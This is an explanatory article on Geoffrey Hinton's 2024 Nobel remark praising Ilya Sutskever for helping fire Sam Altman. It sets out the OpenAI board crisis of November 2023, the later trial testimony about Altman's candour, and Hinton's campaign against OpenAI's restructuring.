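# Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel remark praising Ilya Sutskever for firing Sam Altman

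## What Hinton said and the firing he referred to

On 8 October 2024, hours after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a press conference he was proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The student was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist. As a director, Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Altman, who was back in the job within five days.

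Hinton shared the prize with John Hopfield of Princeton for work on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Nearly all of today's AI uses them. By 2024 Hinton was also one of the best-known people warning about AI's dangers. He had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about them, above all the chance that people lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Research meant to prevent this and other serious harms from AI is called AI safety.

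### The remark and the explanation

The University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor, hosted the press conference online. Hinton spoke from California, where the Nobel committee's call had woken him at one in the morning, and he had slept for only two hours. He began by thanking two mentors, David Rumelhart and Terry Sejnowski, and his students, who he said were "much cleverer than me" and had "actually made things work". He said they had gone on to do great things, and added, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." He ended the subject with "And I think I better leave it there." Hetzner (2024) reported in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* that Hinton had been speaking for barely more than a minute when he made the remark about Altman.

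Hinton made the remark as an aside while thanking people, and nobody had asked him about OpenAI. The University of Toronto's *In his words*, an edited account of the event, includes his thanks to his students but ends them just before the remark.

Later in the same press conference, a reporter asked Hinton what he had meant. According to ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*, he said OpenAI's purpose was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) "and ensure that it was safe". AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hinton then identified Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and said that over time Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", which Hinton thought "unfortunate".

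Hinton criticized Altman over safety and profit, but did not explicitly say that this was why Sutskever acted. Since he was answering a question about the firing, most listeners will infer that it was, and Hinton may well have wanted them to. But even if his criticism was right, the directors could have had some other reason for dismissing Altman. Sutskever could also have shared Hinton's view of Altman and been mistaken.

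Hinton had drawn the same contrast four months earlier. Fortune (2024) quoted a Bloomberg interview in which he said that people interested in safety, "like Ilya Sutskever", had wanted significant resources spent on it, and that people interested in profits, "like Sam Altman", had not. This remark comes closer to giving Sutskever a motive, since it puts the two men on opposite sides of a dispute about safety spending. Because Hinton had made the point before, his October explanation is hard to attribute to tiredness or a reporter's prompting. But the earlier remark describes a disagreement over resources, not the grounds for a dismissal.

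### Hinton, Sutskever and Altman

Hinton supervised Sutskever's doctorate at the University of Toronto. In 2012 they and Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students, built AlexNet, a neural network that identified objects in photographs far more reliably than earlier programs. Many people in the field date the current era of AI from that result. Sutskever was therefore one of the best examples of the clever students who Hinton said had made things work.

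Sutskever went on to Google and left it for OpenAI, which he founded in 2015 with Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others. Musk did much to persuade him to join, according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman, who is not an AI researcher by training, came from Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, and later became OpenAI's chief executive. Sutskever then worked under Altman but also sat on the board, which had the power to dismiss Altman.

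Hinton and his former student Sutskever were still on good terms in October 2024. About an hour after the press conference, Hinton drove to Google's headquarters for a party in his honour, and ABC News listed Sutskever among the guests.

### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit's board, whereas most companies' boards are elected by shareholders and must answer to them for dismissing a successful chief executive. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Training large models then proved to cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and most of the staff moved into it, but the nonprofit's directors still governed the whole organization. Their legal duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit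 everyone. Most of them were independent and held no shares in the business. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, owned a minority stake in the for-profit arm and had no seat on the board.

On paper, a few people with no money at stake could remove the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups without consulting its investors. (OpenAI has since changed this structure.) The founders intended the arrangement as a safeguard in case profit and mission conflicted. Much of the argument over Hinton's remark is about whether November 2023 was such a case.

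### The vote

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year for separate reasons. The remaining members were Altman, Brockman (the chairman), Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

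Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, before the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he agrees that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said removing him was not feasible before the board departures.

Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Hinton's "One of my students fired Sam Altman" is therefore a simplification, but "fired" is a fair word for what Sutskever did, provided nobody takes it to mean that he did it alone. A majority of the six-member board required four votes, so the three independent directors could not have acted without him. Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns, according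 to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Sutskever also wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, using screenshots as evidence.

### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was being fired. Brockman published this account the same night, and O'Brien (2023) reported it in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. In a second call shortly afterwards, Sutskever told Brockman that he had lost his board seat but could stay on as president. Brockman resigned within hours, and several senior researchers then resigned too.

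When the board fired Altman, OpenAI (2023) announced that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors' work. The statement gave no example, and the company declined to supply one. In the statement, the board invoked the mission but did not accuse Altman of neglecting safety or putting profit first. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. At a staff meeting that day, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. The directors explained their decision more fully only later, some of them under oath.

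On Saturday 18 November, investors led by Microsoft began to press for Altman's return, and the board opened talks about it. OpenAI's executives met the directors and told them that the company would not survive without him. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

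That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The four who had voted together on Friday already disagreed, with Sutskever alone on one side. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

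On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati herself wanted to bring them back. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. This changed the board's position, because OpenAI's staff could now leave together, and the charity would then control a company with almost no employees. About 745 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned.

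Sutskever signed the demand for the board's resignation even though he was a director himself. The same day, three days after he told Altman he was fired, he wrote publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions". Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported this in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* before eleven that morning, New York time.

**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct.

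### Why the staff revolted and Sutskever turned

Employees probably signed the letter partly out of loyalty to Altman and partly out of anger at a board that would not say what he had done. Many also had a financial reason to sign. When the board fired Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, giving many of them a chance to turn their shares into cash. The firing put the sale in doubt, and Altman's return rescued it. Nobody can say how many of the 745 signed because of the sale, but it makes the letter poor evidence on whether the directors had judged Altman rightly, since nearly everyone who signed worked for a company whose value seemed to depend on him.

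The revolt surprised Sutskever. He testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", and that he had not expected them to cheer, contrary to one newspaper account. He stayed off the internet for most of the weekend, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff.

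Sutskever also had a stake in the company. When lawyers asked about it, he said he had not been worried that Saturday about losing his equity. His lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth, but at the trial in May 2026 he put it at about $7 billion. Ortutay and O'Brien reported from the trial that he said he changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. That fits his answer to Toner that Saturday, though both accounts come from his own testimony, given nearly two years and two and a half years after the event.

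On this account, Sutskever changed his mind about how much harm removing Altman would do, but not about Altman himself. In October 2025 he confirmed that dismissal had seemed right to him when he wrote the memo, and his criticism of the episode was that an inexperienced board had "rushed" the process. Hinton was proud of the firing but did not mention that Sutskever had publicly regretted it within three days and then helped to undo it. Hinton could reasonably have replied that the regret was about the damage to OpenAI and did not weaken the case against Altman.

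### Sutskever's departure

Sutskever never regained his old position at OpenAI. He announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported the news that evening. In his farewell post, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under its leaders, naming Altman first. This fits poorly with reading Hinton's remark as a tribute to a man who had found Altman careless about safety. But the post is only weak evidence, because farewell posts are usually polite and Sutskever had every reason to part on good terms with a company in which he held a large stake.

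The next month Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence, a company whose stated purpose is to develop AI safely. The name suggests that he thought this work needed to be done outside OpenAI. But when asked under oath why he had left, he didn't mention Altman or safety. He said that he had "a big new vision" and that "it felt more suitable for a new company".

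## Responses to the remark and Hinton's later statements

OpenAI responded to Hinton in a statement to the Associated Press, saying it was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and that these systems "safely serve hundreds of millions of people each week".

That answer is about OpenAI's products, but Hinton's complaint was about Altman's priorities. A company can sell the safest chatbots on the market even if its chief executive cares more about revenue than safety. The number of weekly users is also irrelevant to AGI, which OpenAI had not built and whose safety Hinton had described as part of the company's original purpose. The quoted words do not mention Altman or his firing, but this omission is not an admission, since a company has little to gain from arguing with a new Nobel laureate about its chief executive's motives.

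Searches turn up no direct reply from Altman or Sutskever. Sutskever attended the Google party that day, which suggests that the remark had caused no rift between him and Hinton, if he had heard it by then.

### Press coverage and its errors

Several reporters correctly identified the setting. BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) placed the remark at a University of Toronto press conference and displayed it in large type. Hetzner called the event a press briefing and described the remark as "trashing" OpenAI's chief executive. The university's own write-up skips the line about Altman and goes on to Hinton's thanks to fellow researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. It does include his call for governments to force large companies to provide computing power for safety research.

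Other outlets were unclear about when Hinton made the remark. TechCrunch wrote that he had "accepted" the prize that week and had praised his student "in a speech", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *After Winning Nobel Prize, Geoffrey Hinton Said He Was Proud Ilya Sutskever* (2024). Hinton accepted the prize two months later in Stockholm. Matti (2024), writing for the university, dates the Nobel banquet to 10 December. Hinton returned to the subject of profit there, criticizing technology companies in general, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits” in Nobel Prize acceptance*. The confusion matters a little because readers could easily mistake an unprompted aside for part of a prepared address before the King of Sweden.

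A more serious error concerned the motive for the firing. The rest of the headline of Windows Central's *Nobel Prize winner claims former OpenAI Chief Scientist fired Sam Altman* gave Altman's lack of concern for safety as the reason. A heading in Wccftech's *A Nobel Prize Winner Called Out OpenAI And Its CEO Sam Altman* made the same claim. Hinton had explained why he was proud, but left his listeners to infer why Sutskever acted.

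The first headline probably came from a Reddit post that Windows Central embedded in the article. The poster wrote in the title that Hinton was proud that his student fired Altman, "because Sam is much less concerned with AI safety than with profits". The "because" most naturally explains Hinton's pride, but the headline used it to explain the firing. The words in quotation marks in the headline are closer to the Reddit title than to anything Hinton said. Windows Central also calls him "Hilton" several times in the article.

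Named commentators seem to have said little about the remark and argued instead over whether Hinton deserved a physics prize. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus objected that others had invented back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, before Hinton worked on it. He did not mention Altman. The Retort AI Podcast linked to the remark in the notes for an episode on the AI prizes. Pseudonymous Slashdot readers did discuss the remark. One told Hinton to "just shut up and say thank you", and another called the firing a missed opportunity that a more competent board could have used. Hinton made a similar joke two years later.

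### Hinton's campaign against the restructuring

Hinton next opposed a change to OpenAI's legal structure. On 29 December 2024, Encode (2024), a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, announced that it had filed a brief in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The brief asked the court to block a plan to move control of OpenAI from its nonprofit to a for-profit company. In a supporting statement, Hinton said that OpenAI had made safety promises in its charter and had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit. He said that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field.

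The statement names neither Altman nor Musk, but Gizmodo's *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI* presented it as backing for Musk. This is partly right, since Hinton wanted the injunction that Musk was seeking, but his later comments about Musk are at least as harsh as those about Altman. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by arguing that Musk had no standing to sue and wanted an unfair advantage for his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI also released messages that it said showed Musk favouring a for-profit conversion as early as 2017. These arguments may be good against Musk, but they don't answer Hinton's, since Hinton had no AI company to advance and his point was about what OpenAI had promised the public.

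The Logic, a Canadian business publication, connected the Encode statement to the October remark. Hinton did not make this connection in the statement, but it is sound. In November 2023, four directors with a duty to OpenAI's mission dismissed a chief executive whom investors wanted to keep. Anyone who admired the directors for that had reason to oppose a plan that would take control away from the nonprofit.

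In April 2025 Hinton signed an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", with more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that the signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the charity, to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. They argued that the plan would breach the directors' duty to the public, who are the charity's beneficiaries, and weaken the attorneys general's power to protect them. They also reminded the officials that in 2023 OpenAI's leaders had called such safeguards important for keeping the company on its mission.

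OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would grow stronger as the business grew. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The company's spokesperson said that Anthropic and xAI already had this form, without a nonprofit to support, and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The letter's organizers responded that none of the signatories from OpenAI did. The comparison with rivals is fair but limited, because the letter's complaint was about control, and a charity can become richer while losing the power to overrule the business.

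Later that year, Hinton was among more than 100 signatories of a 4 August letter that called on OpenAI to be more open about the restructuring (Encode, 2025).

### From priorities to character

Between the two letters, Hinton spoke at length about Sutskever and, more cautiously, about Altman in an interview with Steven Bartlett for the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcript dated 16 June; The Singju Post, 2025). Bartlett asked why Sutskever had left OpenAI. "I think he left because he had safety concerns," Hinton said. He explained that the two still had lunch when Sutskever visited his parents in Toronto, but that Sutskever did not talk about what had happened at OpenAI, "so I have no inside information about that". Hinton based his view on knowing Sutskever very well and believing him to be "genuinely concerned with safety". Sutskever gave his own answer under oath four months later and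 did not mention safety.

Hinton said that Sutskever had "a good moral compass" and that Musk had none. When Bartlett asked whether Altman had one, Hinton replied, "We'll see. I don't know Sam, so I don't want to comment on that."

He commented a little anyway when Bartlett pressed him. According to Hinton's paraphrase, Altman had once said that AI would probably kill everyone and was now telling people not to worry too much. Hinton suspected that the change came from "seeking after money" rather than truth. When Bartlett asked whether the motive was money or power, Hinton revised his answer to some combination of the two. He also said he was "fairly sure" that OpenAI had promised a significant share of its computing power to safety research and then reduced that share, though he did not know the precise details.

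In June 2025 Hinton questioned Altman's sincerity but declined to judge his morals. He was later less reserved. TelecomLive's *Sam Altman or Elon Musk* recounts that, when asked whether he trusted Altman or Musk more, he borrowed a senator's line about choosing between Donald Trump and Ted Cruz: "It's like being shot or poisoned."

Hinton compared Sutskever and Altman in an interview with the London newspaper City AM, which Koopman (2026) reported on 5 November in *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg over 'dangerous' tech*. He said that Sutskever was a brilliant scientist with a strong moral compass but was "not so strong on political manipulation", and added, "Sam is the exact opposite." He said he too would have fired Altman, and joked that he would have waited until after a funding round.

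The joke has a serious basis, because the firing had endangered the employees' share sale and the board would probably have met less resistance if it had waited until the employees had been paid. Hinton seems to have concluded that Sutskever was right about Altman but bad at office politics, which is more qualified praise than he gave in 2024.

Hinton's criticism has expanded from Altman's priorities to his character. In October 2024 Hinton said that Altman cared too little about safety compared with profits. Two years later he said, in effect, that Altman lacked a moral compass and was good at manipulating people, and that he would not buy a used car from him. Hinton has not withdrawn the first charge, and someone who held it might easily arrive at the second, but the two need different evidence. Budgets, staffing and product launches can show what a chief executive puts first, while a charge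 of bad character requires testimony from people who dealt with him about whether he told them the truth. The used-car remark is about honesty, so it is closer than the 2024 explanation to the board's stated reason for firing Altman, that he had not been "consistently candid".

Musk v. Altman went to trial in April and May 2026, and the public heard a good deal of testimony about Altman's honesty. This may have changed Hinton's mind between the two interviews, but that is only a guess.

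### How much weight Hinton's opinion deserves

Hinton has reasons to favour Sutskever. Sutskever was his student, and the two founded a small company with Krizhevsky, DNNresearch, based on AlexNet. They auctioned it among large technology firms. Google won, and Hinton then worked there for about ten years.

His judgment of Altman also relies on his judgment of Sutskever. When Bartlett suggested that a good man's departure from OpenAI was itself informative, Hinton agreed that it gave "some reason to believe that there's a problem there". That inference is reasonable as a first clue, but it cannot independently support Sutskever's decision to fire Altman, because drawing it assumes that Sutskever's judgment was sound.

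Hinton's past employment at Google, which competes directly with OpenAI, raises a different suspicion of bias. ABC News observed in 2024 that Hinton "stops short of criticizing his former employer". He told Bartlett that he had left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, that he had timed his exit so he could talk freely about AI safety at a conference, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety. He said people at a big company "kind of censor" themselves because harming it feels wrong. In the same interview he said Google had "behaved very responsibly" in holding back its early chatbots, and contrasted it with OpenAI, which had no reputation to lose and could take the risk. Hinton conceded that Google may have been protecting its reputation, but he still judged it more kindly than he judged Altman.

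However, Hinton has criticized many people besides Altman. He told City AM that the concentration of AI in a few American firms was "particularly dangerous" because of the character of people like Altman, Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, and his used-car line was about all three. This shows that he has no special grudge against OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that he doesn't favour Google, because Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies also compete with Google.

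His remarks about the whole industry are better evidence of fairness. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying in an interview, "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits," and reports no exemption for Google. He also told Bartlett that YouTube, which Google owns, shows people more and more extreme material because that sells advertisements, and that it needs regulation. He would have been unlikely to choose that example if he were protecting his former employer.

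These wider criticisms complicate the case against Altman in particular. Fortune (2025) reported Hinton's prediction that rich people would use AI to replace workers, with "a huge rise in profits", and Fortune (2026) noted that he blamed the economic system for this rather than the technology. He told Bartlett that big companies are legally required to try to maximize profits. If the system produces the behaviour, a different chief executive at OpenAI might have done much the same, and firing Altman would have achieved little. Hinton could answer that OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to resist this pressure, so who ran the company and who could remove him mattered more there than elsewhere. That would also explain why Hinton fought the restructuring.

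Hinton did not witness the firing, and he said in 2025 that he did not know Altman and had never heard from Sutskever what went on. He is a close friend of Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman. His views on what AI companies owe the public deserve attention because he is a leading expert on the technology, but the directors' own testimony is much stronger evidence of why the board acted.

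## Testimony on why the board removed Altman

Many people who heard Hinton's remark took it to mean that Sutskever had fired Altman over safety. That explanation dates from the days after the November 2023 firing, when reporters quoted unnamed people who described a dispute inside OpenAI over safety and the speed of commercial releases, with Sutskever on the cautious side. The board complained only about Altman's candour. Later accounts combined the two explanations. Fortune (2025) gave the original reason as concern about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety".

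Andrew Marantz and Ronan Farrow spoke to more than 100 people while investigating Altman for The New Yorker. They found no single decisive piece of evidence, but they did find a long series of smaller incidents that had convinced Altman's colleagues they could not rely on what he told them. Another theory was that a secret technical advance had frightened the directors, and "What did Ilya see?" became a common question in Silicon Valley, Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

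### The law firm's review and Toner's account

After Altman's return, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including some with the former directors. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that worries about whether the company's products were safe or secure had not prompted the firing, and neither had the speed of its work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman.

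This contradicts the 2023 story about safety and speed. But the summary is only a few paragraphs long and gives no example of what Altman had said or concealed, and OpenAI released it while announcing its full confidence in him and his return to the board. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" means only that nothing he did forced the directors to fire him. WilmerHale also found that they had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement about candour had accurately given their reasons. Its criticism was that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and had given Altman no chance to answer.

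D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still a director when the board unanimously endorsed Altman in March 2024. His support would be strange if he still thought Altman was a danger to the world, though the company's near-collapse may have changed his view of the alternatives.

Toner gave her first long account two months later, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she rejected the theory about a frightening technical advance. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Whenever they raised a concern, Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation, so for a long time they did nothing. Eventually, she said, all four directors who fired him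 concluded that they could not believe him, which was "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board".

Toner and OpenAI, WilmerHale's client, had opposite interests. OpenAI had just reinstated Altman and would not have wanted a safety scandal. Toner had lost her board seat and would have looked better if she could say she had stopped something dangerous. Yet both gave lost trust as the reason for the firing, and their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone. Toner blames Altman for the loss of trust, while the summary leaves open who was to blame.

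Toner also described a quarrel in October 2023. She had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she said Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever calls it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article. He objected to a director praising a competitor, and could not remember what the paper had criticized. He also says he supported her removal at one point, so he was willing to lose the director most publicly associated with AI safety only weeks before they voted together to remove Altman.

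### What Sutskever put in his memo

Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025 is the fullest public account of his reasons. He had been talking to the three independent directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the resulting memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

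Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He later confirmed that this had been his view. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He wrote a similar memo criticizing Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not received by the time of the deposition.

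Most of the episodes the lawyers asked Sutskever about concern office politics. Dario Amodei, who later headed Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, which he thought Altman should have refused outright. In another episode, Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In a further section, Sutskever accused Altman of subtle retaliation against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour.

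OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever mainly about his sources. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. She had also told him the Y Combinator story, which she had heard from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he did not speak to the human resources executive who had attended some of Murati's meetings with Altman. Asked why he had not gone to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also said he had "fully believed" Murati.

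This is a serious weakness in a document that helped to remove a chief executive, and WilmerHale's finding that the board held no full inquiry makes it worse. The memo still has some value, because Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him in the Pachocki episode, and Murati directly witnessed her own dealings with Altman. She later repeated the main charges under oath, but her testimony offers no such support for the Y Combinator story.

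### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

Only one item the lawyers discussed bears directly on safety. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought GPT-4 Turbo had to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed new models before release. GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, was a faster, cheaper version of OpenAI's best model.

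Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

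Murati did have first-hand knowledge. In a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

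Accounts of what happened next conflict. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. TokenFeed, a digest of the trial coverage, reports that Murati sent the model through the DSB anyway. TokenFeed is a weak source, but Molo was arguing for his client, and he presented his version as an assumption in questions to an expert witness. If Murati did send the model for review, her vigilance protected the safety process and the public was never exposed to an unreviewed model, but Altman's statement to her would still have been false.

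The directors had heard of other incidents involving safety procedures. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 Altman told them OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment in India as one of the red flags that led to the firing.

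These incidents suggest that safety had something to do with the decision, but in each one the complaint against Altman is about what he told people or failed to tell them. The directors had similar complaints that did not involve safety. For instance, they were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

### The trial

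Several of these people testified to the jury within a week at the May 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, some in person and some on video. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" for the firing, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a longer version of her answer, in which she also cited his "manipulation of board processes" and complaints about his management from two members of his inner team.

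McCauley's reasons were close to Toner's. She cited lies, resistance to oversight, worries among senior staff and "repeated crisis events", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. She also said other people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. She went further than Toner in connecting this to safety, testifying that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board could really oversee the for-profit business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

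Murati agreed with much of the directors' description of Altman but not with their decision to remove him. She accused him of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he had created chaos and undermined her as technology chief. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). TokenFeed quotes her as calling her criticism "completely management related", so the person with the best evidence of a false statement about a safety review treated it as a management problem.

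Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. He confirmed the memo's main charges and said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". According to Reuters, he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. This is the closest he has come in public to giving the reason that people read into Hinton's remark. But his criticism was that such conduct would hurt a company's pursuit of any ambitious goal, and he did not say that Altman cared too little about safety.

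Altman took the stand the next day. Musk's lawyer asked him about the testimony that he was dishonest, and he rejected it, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He has an interest in saying so, and four former colleagues had testified otherwise. Their testimony is not fully independent, though, because Sutskever relied on Murati, and the independent directors relied partly on both of them.

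### How far to trust Sutskever's account

Sutskever testified nearly two years after the firing and could not remember a good deal, including what D'Angelo had said when asking for the memo. The published transcript also contains only excerpts, jumping from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300. Late in the day, Sutskever's lawyer objected that "the reasons for Sam's termination have been made clear" and that Eddy was asking about small details. If Sutskever had given those reasons in full earlier, some of that testimony may be in the missing pages, and it may have covered safety.

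However, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so testimony from Sutskever, a co-founder, that he had fired Altman for neglecting safety would have been among their best evidence. The reports of his appearance at the trial contain nothing so direct.

Sutskever also had a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. His shares in the company were worth about $5 billion in November 2025, a month after the deposition, and more by the trial. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, "because I don't know who else it would be". His confirmation that he had thought Altman a habitual liar is more believable as a result, since it could only hurt the company. His silence about safety is less informative, because he might have preferred not to call the chief executive reckless with a dangerous technology while he had billions of dollars at stake.

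Eddy hinted in her questions that loyalty to Anthropic was another motive for the firing. She established that Toner once had ties to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and that Holden Karnofsky, who had also been associated with it, was married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Such loyalty cannot explain Sutskever's vote, whatever these ties suggest about Toner, because he disliked her praise of Anthropic and opposed the merger with it.

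### Whether dishonesty was the safety problem

The simplest reading is that the board fired Altman for dishonesty and bad management, and that OpenAI's line of work was incidental. A furniture company's directors might also dismiss a chief executive who lied to them and set his managers against each other. Farrow told WNYC that some of Altman's critics take roughly this view, arguing that conflicting statements from the head of such an important company are dysfunctional even if you care only about profit. The board's statement, WilmerHale's findings, Murati's testimony and most of the memo fit this reading well.

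The other reading is that Altman's dishonesty was itself the safety problem. To hold OpenAI to its mission, the independent directors relied on him to tell them what the company was building, what it was about to release and which checks each model had passed. If they could not believe him, they could not know when to intervene, and their power to dismiss him would have been of little use. The danger would grow as the systems became more capable, which seems to have been McCauley's point about rising stakes.

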